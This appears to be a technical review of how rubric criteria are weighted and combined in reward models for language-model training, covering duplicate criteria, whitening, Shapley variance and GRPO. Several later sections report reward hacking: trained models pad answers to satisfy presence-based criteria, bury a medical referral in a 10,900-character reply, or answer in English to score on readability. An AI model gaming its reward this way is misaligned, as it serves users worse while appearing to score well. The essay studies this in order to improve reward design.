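Suppose a rubric has two strong criteria that each choose the better answer 90% of the time and two weak ones that do so 60% of the time, all with independent errors. The strong criteria's verdicts have a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.04 for the weak ones. Whitening the verdicts gives each strong criterion a weight of 0.69 and each weak one 0.89. When the two pairs favor different answers, the weighted total therefore favors the weak pair's choice, even though the strong pair would be right in 36 out of 37 such cases.

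RRD's assumption about the signal excludes this example, but unlabeled verdicts can't show whether the assumption holds.

### How much the weights contribute

The RRD study tested its rubrics on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers in the version it used, and on PPE, which has about 10,200 human preferences. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer, in percent:

| Rubric and weights | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1-405B, PPE |
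|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary rubric written from sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, model-assigned weights | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, RRD's criteria added 14.4 points before any special weighting. Whitening added another 3.3 points, and asking a model to assign the weights instead added 2.4. Whitening's advantage was therefore 0.9 points, or about three pairs of answers. Its advantage on PPE was 1.1 points, which is more convincing because the sample is much larger.

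The 14.4 points don't show that removing redundant criteria helps, because RRD also breaks up broad criteria and removes misaligned ones, and the paper doesn't test the redundancy filter by itself. The choice of sample answers mattered more than the weights. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 54.3% when the sample answers came from GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1-8B instead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

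A test of RRD's stopping rule gives some support for whitening. When the method continued until 20 rejections instead of 15, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with whitened weights. According to the paper, later criteria are more correlated, and whitening limits the resulting loss of accuracy. But accuracy with equal weights also rose and fell by a few points at lower rejection thresholds, so some of this difference is probably noise.

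The researchers also used RRD as a reward to train two small models on 4,000 prompts. They report that the reward rose by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for other rubrics. These percentages aren't comparable, because each method measures progress with its own rubric. Scores on BiGGen Bench, a separate test of open-ended answers, are more informative:

| Reward in training | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1-8B |
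|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9 | 67.0 |
| RRD, equal weights | 81.3 | 68.6 |
| RRD, model-assigned weights | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 82.8 | 71.1 |

Whitening accounts for 1.5 points of Qwen's 4.9-point gain and 2.5 points of Llama's 4.1-point gain. Model-assigned weights did slightly worse than equal weights for both models, although they had improved the judges' accuracy. A weighting that helps a judge choose between two answers may not make a better reward, though gaps of less than a point could easily be chance.

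### Weights from judgments of importance

In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) calculate weights from importance instead of correlation. A language model compares every pair of criteria and picks the one that matters more for the prompt, or rates them equal. It makes each comparison in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two results agree. The more important criterion should have $\alpha$ times the weight of the other. These ratios usually can't all hold exactly, so the method finds compromise weights from the principal eigenvector of the matrix of ratios. If the comparisons are too inconsistent, the model repeats them.

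This study gives a cleaner test of weights than the RRD study, because every method used the same criteria and the same verdicts. Averaged over six sets of answer pairs, the results were:

| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal | 73.0% |
| Importance categories, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* | 74.5% |
| Whitened | 74.7% |
| Pairwise importance | 75.7% |

Pairwise importance had the highest accuracy on all six benchmarks. Its advantage over whitening averaged about a point. Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may have helped their method. The whitening result agrees with the RRD study. With the criteria held fixed, better weights seem to improve accuracy by a few points at most.

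In one of Yang and colleagues' motivating examples, equal weights let a less informative answer beat a better one because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. Their method doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The model's comparison of two overlapping criteria can be a tie, which leaves their weights equal. If a fourth criterion ranks above each of the three, it gets $\alpha$ times the weight of each, or $\alpha/(\alpha+3)$ of the total, so it outweighs them together only when $\alpha$ is greater than 3. With $\alpha=2$, the three overlapping criteria still have 60% of the weight.

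Yang and colleagues also trained three models with each reward. On BiGGen Bench, whitened weights beat equal weights by 0.7 to 2.8 points, and pairwise weights beat whitened ones by another 0.6 to 1.4. But on Arena-Hard, a test that compares models' answers, Qwen2.5-7B won 55.5% of comparisons after training with whitened weights and 56.2% with equal ones. For a rubric with 20 criteria, the pairwise method also needs 380 model calls per prompt, and another 380 if the comparisons need revision.

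### The case for keeping near-duplicates

How often a criterion is repeated may indicate its importance. Suppose five people independently write rubrics, and each has an 80% chance of including an important requirement and a 20% chance of including a minor one. On average, four will include the important requirement and one will include the minor one. Pooling their criteria without removing duplicates gives the important requirement four times the weight. Keeping only one copy of each gives the two requirements equal weight.

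*Many Voices, One Reward* uses this argument to keep similar criteria from models in five roles, such as user, domain expert and educator. It also tested having a language model merge overlapping criteria and remove conflicting ones, which lowered accuracy for all five models tested. With Qwen2.5-32B, for example, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 59.2% on RewardBench-2 and from 65.1% to 57.1% on JudgeBench.

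Something other than the loss of repeated emphasis may explain these large drops. The merging step also removed conflicting criteria and may have produced long criteria that were harder to judge. Shorter rubrics also produce more ties, and RewardBench-2 counts a tie between a good and a bad answer as an error. The five roles aren't fully independent either, because one language model plays them all, given the same sample answer. The method also deletes the second copy when two roles write the same sentence, even though this should count as strong agreement if agreement between roles indicates importance.

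No single role seems essential, since removing one usually changed accuracy only moderately across the models tested. But with Qwen2.5-3B, a rubric from only one role scored between 33.0% and 37.8% on RewardBench-2, compared with 51.2% for all five. This suggests the roles overlap, so leave-one-out would assign each of them little importance even though accuracy depends on having several.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of deduplicating criteria automatically, and neither consistently improved the rubrics. Language models made several passes to identify redundant criteria. Removing every criterion flagged in any pass also removed distinct criteria, while removing only those flagged in all passes left duplicates.

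Tkachenko and colleagues also pooled five draft rubrics without removing any criteria. The pooled rubrics averaged 103 criteria, compared with 21 for the best single draft. The researchers ranked eight models' answers with each rubric and measured the correlation with rankings from expert-written rubrics. Pooling raised the average correlation from 0.364 to 0.402 and helped on all four benchmarks, so repetition didn't ruin these rubrics. The gain could come from wider coverage, extra weight on repeated ideas or averaging out the judge's errors, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

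The full Rubricon method did better still, with a correlation of 0.428 and only 32 criteria. Its pruning step removes criteria that weaker models satisfy noticeably more often than stronger ones, and criteria that an evasive or poor answer could satisfy. It does not test for redundancy. In one example, a user asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough for a friend with severe throat swelling after eating peanuts. Rubricon removed a criterion against describing such medicine as adequate, because an answer could pass by not mentioning medicine. It kept a similar criterion requiring the answer to say that the medicine isn't enough. The two criteria overlap but are not equally useful, and the pass rates of weak answers help show which one to keep.

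Under the all-must-pass rule, repeating a requirement can't give it more weight, so there is less reason to keep near-duplicates. Each copy also gives the judge another chance to fail a correct answer. Under a weighted sum, a developer can remove the copies without losing their emphasis by keeping the best-worded criterion and giving it the group's combined weight. The developer can then test whether the repetition was a useful sign of importance by comparing this rubric with the original and with one where the remaining criterion keeps only its own weight.

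## What a model learns from overlapping criteria

Two rubrics can catch exactly the same flawed answers and still train a model differently. In the running example, deleting B changes no verdict under the all-must-pass rule, so B's leave-one-out importance is zero. But many training methods use a weighted sum, where B adds points for a quality that A already rewards.

Suppose the 100 answers in the example are one policy's attempts at the same prompt, and each criterion is worth 1 point:

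| Answers | Reward with A, B and C | Compared with average | Reward with A and C | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 that fail A and B | 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 20 that fail C | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 40 that satisfy everything | 3 | +1 | 2 | +0.6 |

Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely. With B in the rubric, the 20 answers that fail C score the average of 2, so at first training does not discourage the fault C catches. Without B, training discourages both faults equally. As the policy learns to satisfy A and B, the average rises and answers that fail C start to score below it. Including the duplicate, B, therefore delays learning to satisfy C, even though C is the only criterion with leave-one-out importance for catching faults.

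### From points to updates

Most of the studies below train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, analyze how it behaves when the reward is a sum of several parts. Each answer $g$ gets an advantage,

$$A_g=\frac{R_g-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely. Let $X_{j,g}$ be the points that answer $g$ earns from criterion $j$. Since the reward is the sum of these points,

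$$A_g=\sum_j\frac{X_{j,g}-\bar X_j}{\sigma_R}$$

If two criteria have the same weight and always get the same verdict, their terms in this sum are identical. Their shared theme then has twice the influence on the policy that it would have with only one of them.

A simplified update makes this more precise. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\eta R}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For small $\eta$, the average points from criterion $j$ change at the rate

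$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb E[X_j]=\mathrm{Cov}(X_j,R)$$

Real models can't adjust each answer's probability separately, so this is only an approximation. The same formula applies to qualities that no criterion mentions. If longer answers tend to earn higher rewards, answers will tend to get longer.

### Dividing the variance of the reward

To calculate effective weights, let $v(S)$ be the variance of the points from the criteria in $S$:

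$$v(S)=\mathrm{Var}\Bigl(\sum_{j\in S}X_j\Bigr)$$

Adding criterion $i$ to $S$ raises this by $\mathrm{Var}(X_i)$ plus twice its covariance with each criterion already there. Leave-one-out importance is the increase when all the others are present:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i=\mathrm{Var}(X_i)+2\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j)$$

In a random order, each of the other criteria comes before $i$ half the time. The Shapley value therefore counts each covariance once instead of twice:

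$$\phi_i=\mathrm{Var}(X_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j)=\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,R)$$

Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari proved this in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) while looking for a fair way to divide an investment portfolio's risk among its assets. *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (2021) derives the same formula. Dividing $\phi_i$ by $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ gives the criterion's effective weight.

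Two positively correlated criteria have a positive dividend here, so leave-one-out overstates their share. When $v$ counts catches, leave-one-out understates the share of A and B.

Suppose A and B are identical, C is independent of them, and each criterion's points have a variance of 1. The reward is $2X_A+X_C$, so its variance is $4+1=5$.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
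| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

A and B have 67% of the written weight and 80% of the effective weight. A developer could change this in several ways:

| Change to the rubric | Theme's written weight | Theme's effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 80% |
| Merge A and B into one 1-point criterion | 50% | 50% |
| Merge A and B into one 2-point criterion | 67% | 80% |
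| Delete both | 0% | 0% |

In the simplified update, the policy learns the theme twice as fast as C, even though the theme's effective weight is 80%, four times that of C. Average points from A rise at a rate of 2 and those from C at a rate of 1. The variance ratio is 4 to 1 because the reward also counts each improvement on the theme twice. The 2 to 1 ratio is therefore the better guide to what the model learns, while the 4 to 1 ratio shows which criteria account for differences in reward. A single 2-point criterion for the theme would produce the same ratios, but in that case someone would have chosen the extra weight.

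Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues' result also means that grouping criteria doesn't change their total share of the variance. If a developer treats A and B as one player, the pair gets 4, the sum of their separate values. With catches, by contrast, the Shapley total for a theme can depend on how many criteria express it. The variance version takes little computation because it needs only the covariances between criteria. A developer could use stored scores to calculate it for all 89 active items in Gaebler and colleagues' reward.

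### When a criterion teaches nothing

If all or none of the answers in a group satisfy a criterion, each answer earns the average score on it, so the criterion's term in the advantage is zero. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) uses this convention for separately normalized objectives, and *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows that the whole gradient is zero when all the rewards in a group are equal.

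For a 1-point criterion that a share $p$ of answers satisfies, the variance is $p(1-p)$. If the policy satisfies A, B and C half the time, the duplicates A and B together have 80% of the effective weight. If it later satisfies A and B 95% of the time and C still half the time, the pair's variance is $4\times0.0475=0.19$ and C's is 0.25, so the pair's effective weight falls to 43%. Duplicates therefore distort training most while the policy is still learning their theme.

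A criterion with no effective weight can still be worth keeping. If the policy later starts to fail it, its points will vary again and training will discourage the failures. That won't happen if the developer has deleted the criterion.

Some of the variance comes from the judge. *RAR^2* (2026) separates stable differences between answers from noise in judging the same answer. If a judge decided a 1-point criterion by tossing a coin, the verdicts would have the highest possible variance, 0.25, but the policy would learn nothing consistent from them. A developer can reduce this problem by grading each answer twice and calculating the covariance between a criterion's points in one run and the total reward in the other, so that independent errors average out.

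### Making every criterion vary equally

Ichihara and colleagues tested what happens when one part of a reward varies more than another. They trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. In the training curves they show, readability varied more than accuracy between translations. Training Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model answered in simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. A separate judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

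The proposed remedy is to standardize each reward before adding them up. With this change, the Llama model reached 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability, and won 68.8% of comparisons with the original. This is good evidence that a higher-variance part of the reward can crowd out another part during training.

Standardizing doesn't correct for duplicate criteria, though. In the example with A, B and C, every criterion already has a variance of 1, so standardizing changes nothing. The correlation between a criterion's points and the advantage is still 0.89 for A and B and 0.45 for C. Ichihara and colleagues include these covariance terms in their formula, but they assume that the rewards are uncorrelated when they prove that standardized rewards all have equal influence.

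### Equal weights without equal influence

Influence can also differ because a judge is more decisive about some criteria than others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study judges that give a continuous score for each criterion, based on how much more probable the judge considers "Yes" than "No". The reward gain of criterion $k$, written $\Delta_k$, is the judge's average score for answers that really satisfy it minus the average for answers that don't. The criterion's coefficient in the expected reward is then $w_k\Delta_k$ instead of $w_k$. With the small model Mistral-7B as judge, the gains averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3. A criterion with a gain one standard deviation above the average therefore has about 2.5 times the influence of one with a gain that far below it, even if their written weights are equal. The coefficients of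 duplicate criteria add up, so two copies with a gain of 10 have the same total coefficient as one criterion with a gain of 20 if all the weights are equal.

The obvious remedy is to rescale the scores so that every criterion has the same gain. Fan and colleagues did this using the correct labels and measured how often the reward put a whole group of answers in the right order:

| Type of score | PointRubric, before → after | RubricHub-6, before → after |
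|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.30% → 70.26% | 14.87% → 12.39% |
| Probability | 74.58% → 71.70% | 13.45% → 12.57% |
| Yes or no | 31.41% → 30.70% | 2.30% → 3.01% |

Accuracy fell in five of the six cases, partly because dividing by a small gain enlarges the criterion's errors. Suppose one criterion has a gain of 2 and a typical error of 1, and another has a gain of 20 and a typical error of 4. After rescaling, the errors are 0.5 and 0.2, so the first criterion, which the judge finds harder to assess, now adds more noise than the second. Unequal gains can also help. For Mistral-7B on PointRubric, raw scores correctly ordered 99.0% of pairs when the gains favored the better answer and 86.4% when they favored the worse one.

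Fan and colleagues instead clip extreme scores, which limits how much any criterion can add to the difference between two answers. They used the clipped scores as a GRPO reward for writing prompts. Training on raw scores raised the model's WritingBench score from 43.3 to 45.8, while training on clipped scores from the same judge and criteria raised it to 52.2, averaged over three seeds.

The ranking results can't show whether duplicates get too much reward. Fan and colleagues define the right order by the number of criteria each answer satisfies, so an answer that satisfies two copies of one requirement ranks above one that satisfies a single different requirement. Under this definition, correcting for duplicates would look like a mistake. The definition also makes it unsurprising that the benchmark's official importance weights lowered accuracy in four of ten settings.

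### Different criteria that reward the same strategy

Criteria can have different meanings and still reward the same behavior. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing a fact, disclaimer or type of formatting, had 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which require that claims be true or that the answer avoid something, had 8.6%. A longer answer can satisfy more of the presence-based criteria, even though each may reward something different.

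Suppose a rubric has nine presence-based criteria and one absence-based criterion, all with a variance of 1. If each pair of presence-based criteria has a correlation of 0.3 and the absence-based criterion is independent of them, the nine presence-based criteria have 90% of the written weight and 97% of the effective weight. If the absence-based criterion instead has a correlation of −0.11 with each of the others, its covariance with the reward is about zero. With a stronger negative correlation, training would make the policy worse at satisfying it.

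Mahmoud and colleagues found that training increased satisfaction of presence-based criteria from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. They also compared answers from a medical model trained with a strong judge to answers from the original model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

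These results fit the variance explanation, but Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They didn't train models on different mixtures of criteria, and they ran only one seed for each setup. The small weight on absence-based criteria could explain the result even if the criteria were uncorrelated, because a reward that rarely penalizes errors does little to train the policy to avoid them.

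### Changing the weights or changing the combining rule

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether better weights are enough. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with a weighted-sum reward and measured two things. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that played no part in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The table gives both scores, with averages over three seeds for the trained models:

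| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a shorter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-must-pass groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The model trained with the weighted sum wrote answers four times as long as before. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it produced 10,900 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for the case, one of which required it not to bury the referral in a long text.

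The researchers adjusted the weights by tripling those of critical criteria, setting those of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and penalizing needless tests. Critical criteria made up 13.5% of the rubric and duplicates 11.3%. If all the weights had started equal, the critical criteria's share of the total weight would have risen to about 38%. Appropriateness still didn't improve, which is strong evidence that badly chosen weights alone didn't cause this failure.

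The paper attributes the problem to compensation, meaning that under a weighted sum, an answer that misses a critical decision can make up the points by satisfying easier criteria. Before training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a simple paraphrase changed it.

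Grouping criteria changes this incentive. Suppose a critical criterion and an easy one each have a weight of 1, and the policy satisfies them 10% and 90% of the time, independently. Under a weighted sum, a small increase in either rate adds the same amount to the reward. If the policy earns the combined weight of 2 only when it satisfies both, the expected reward is $2\times p_{\text{critical}}\times p_{\text{easy}}$. A small increase in the critical criterion's rate then adds nine times as much as the same increase in the easy one's.

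ProRubric, the paper's own method, rewrites each checklist as two to five dimensions and adds a failure condition to each. The simpler all-must-pass groups keep every criterion word for word and recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, so two copies in a group still count double. Appropriateness improved by nine points even though duplicates kept their double weight, which suggests that duplication was at most a small part of the problem.

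This doesn't show that duplicates are harmless, because the adjusted rubric changed several kinds of criteria at once and kept the many distinct criteria that reward longer answers. The results also differ by subject. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points. Even in medicine, appropriateness was well below the untrained model's 54.1 under every reward with a changed combining rule.

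### Removing duplicates or dropping criteria at random

The simplest remedy for duplicates is to merge them before training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several models write checklists for the same question, then prompts a model to keep the criteria most of them agree on and remove duplicates. Agreement determines whether a criterion stays but doesn't increase its weight. This prevents accidental double counting, but it doesn't remove distinct criteria that all reward longer answers.

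In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each training step. They score all answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so the rewards remain comparable. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger judge to score the model on other benchmarks. Late in training, dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The best scores during training were much closer with and without dropout, so the main benefit was a smaller decline later in training.

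Random dropping often leaves one copy of a duplicated criterion in place. If a requirement appears in $r$ criteria and each is dropped with probability $f$, the requirement disappears with probability $f^r$. For two copies and $f=0.5$, that is 25% of steps. Block Dropout, a variant of Rubric Dropout, groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole, so the requirement disappears in 50% of steps. It scored higher than ordinary Rubric Dropout in both subjects and at every model size tested.

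Both versions of dropout multiply each criterion's average contribution by $1-f$ before GRPO standardizes the rewards, so a duplicated theme keeps its 2-to-1 advantage at that stage. GRPO then divides by a standard deviation that depends on which criteria remain, which changes this ratio. In the example with A, B and C and $f=0.5$, averaging over all possible subsets gives the theme 1.9 times the pull of C with independent dropping and 1.3 times with Block Dropout. The study always keeps at least three criteria, so it wouldn't apply dropout to a rubric this small. The change is probably smaller in long rubrics.

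Yang and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call an intuition rather than an established mechanism. Dropout adds the most noise to an answer's advantage when that advantage depends on a single criterion, which may slow the learning of shortcuts. They also tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary most within a group. Late in training, it scored 27.0% in medicine, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. Each result comes from one training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

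### Dependency graphs and changing weights

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, address credit that depends on another criterion. Their method, GEAR, uses a graph that records which criteria are prerequisites for others and which apply only in certain circumstances. If criterion $i$ has a judge's score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, GEAR replaces it with

$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\bigl(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

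where the product covers the criteria that $i$ depends on. The constant $\lambda_{ji}$ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that determines whether $i$ applies at all. In the bicarbonate rubric, a developer could make the right formula a strong prerequisite for the step-by-step calculation. An answer that carefully works through the wrong formula would then earn $0.2\times0.7=0.14$ points for its calculation instead of 0.7.

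Compared with a weighted sum, GEAR raised the average score on three benchmarks from 66.4 to 72.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66.6 to 73.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. It also reduced the credit given for criteria whose prerequisites weren't met by 96.5%. But it doesn't remove double credit. If A is a prerequisite for its copy B, an answer that satisfies both still earns full points for each.

In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) change the weights during training. For each criterion, they estimate how well the highest-reward answers in each group satisfy it, giving a number $P_k$ from 0 to 1, and multiply the criterion's weight by approximately $(1-P_k)^2$. They then rescale the weights to keep the total the same. The better of the method's two versions beat the best fixed rule in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, with average gains of 1.4 to 2.5 points.

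This weighting limits the effect of duplicates only after the policy has begun to learn their theme, so the theme still gets an early advantage. If $P_k$ is the same for A, B and C, the duplicates, A and B, keep two-thirds of the weight. If $P_k$ reaches 0.8 for A and B while C is at 0.4, the multipliers are 0.04 and 0.36, and the duplicates' share of the weight falls to 18%.

Stricter combining rules don't always help. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, removing all credit when a prerequisite failed gave average scores of about 64, lower than the weighted sum gave. Huang and colleagues found that a reward emphasizing the lowest criterion score also did worse on average than a weighted sum. In the ProRubric study, partial credit within each dimension worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the medical gains may come more from judging related criteria together than from strictness.

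### From importance scores to learned priorities

The argument that a misleading importance score can give a model the wrong priorities depends on several links, and researchers have tested only some of them:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Copying a criterion increases its theme's share of a weighted-sum reward | Follows from the mathematics |
| A part of the reward that varies more can crowd out another part | Measured by Ichihara and colleagues in translation |
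| The combining rule changes what a model learns from the same criteria | Measured in the ProRubric study, most clearly in medicine and dialogue |
| Dropping similar criteria together improves the trained model | Measured by Yang and colleagues |
| Copying one criterion makes a trained model favor its theme | Inferred |
| A developer's use of leave-one-out or Shapley scores leads to worse learned priorities | Inferred |

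Block Dropout comes closest to testing the effect of copies, but it also removes more of the reward's variance at each step. Yang and colleagues report that this extra variance removal doesn't fully explain the improvement. The small training gains from RRD's whitened weights also fit the idea that correlated criteria get too much weight, although whitening can also change the weights of accurate criteria that merely agree.

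None of these experiments adds a copy of one criterion, retrains the model and measures how its priorities change. In the running example, a developer might leave B in the rubric because its leave-one-out score of zero makes it look harmless. Keeping B would remove the initial pressure to satisfy C, but the calculation doesn't show how long this effect would last in a real model. The policy might learn A's theme within a few steps and then turn to C, or it might settle into a style of answer that makes C harder to learn.
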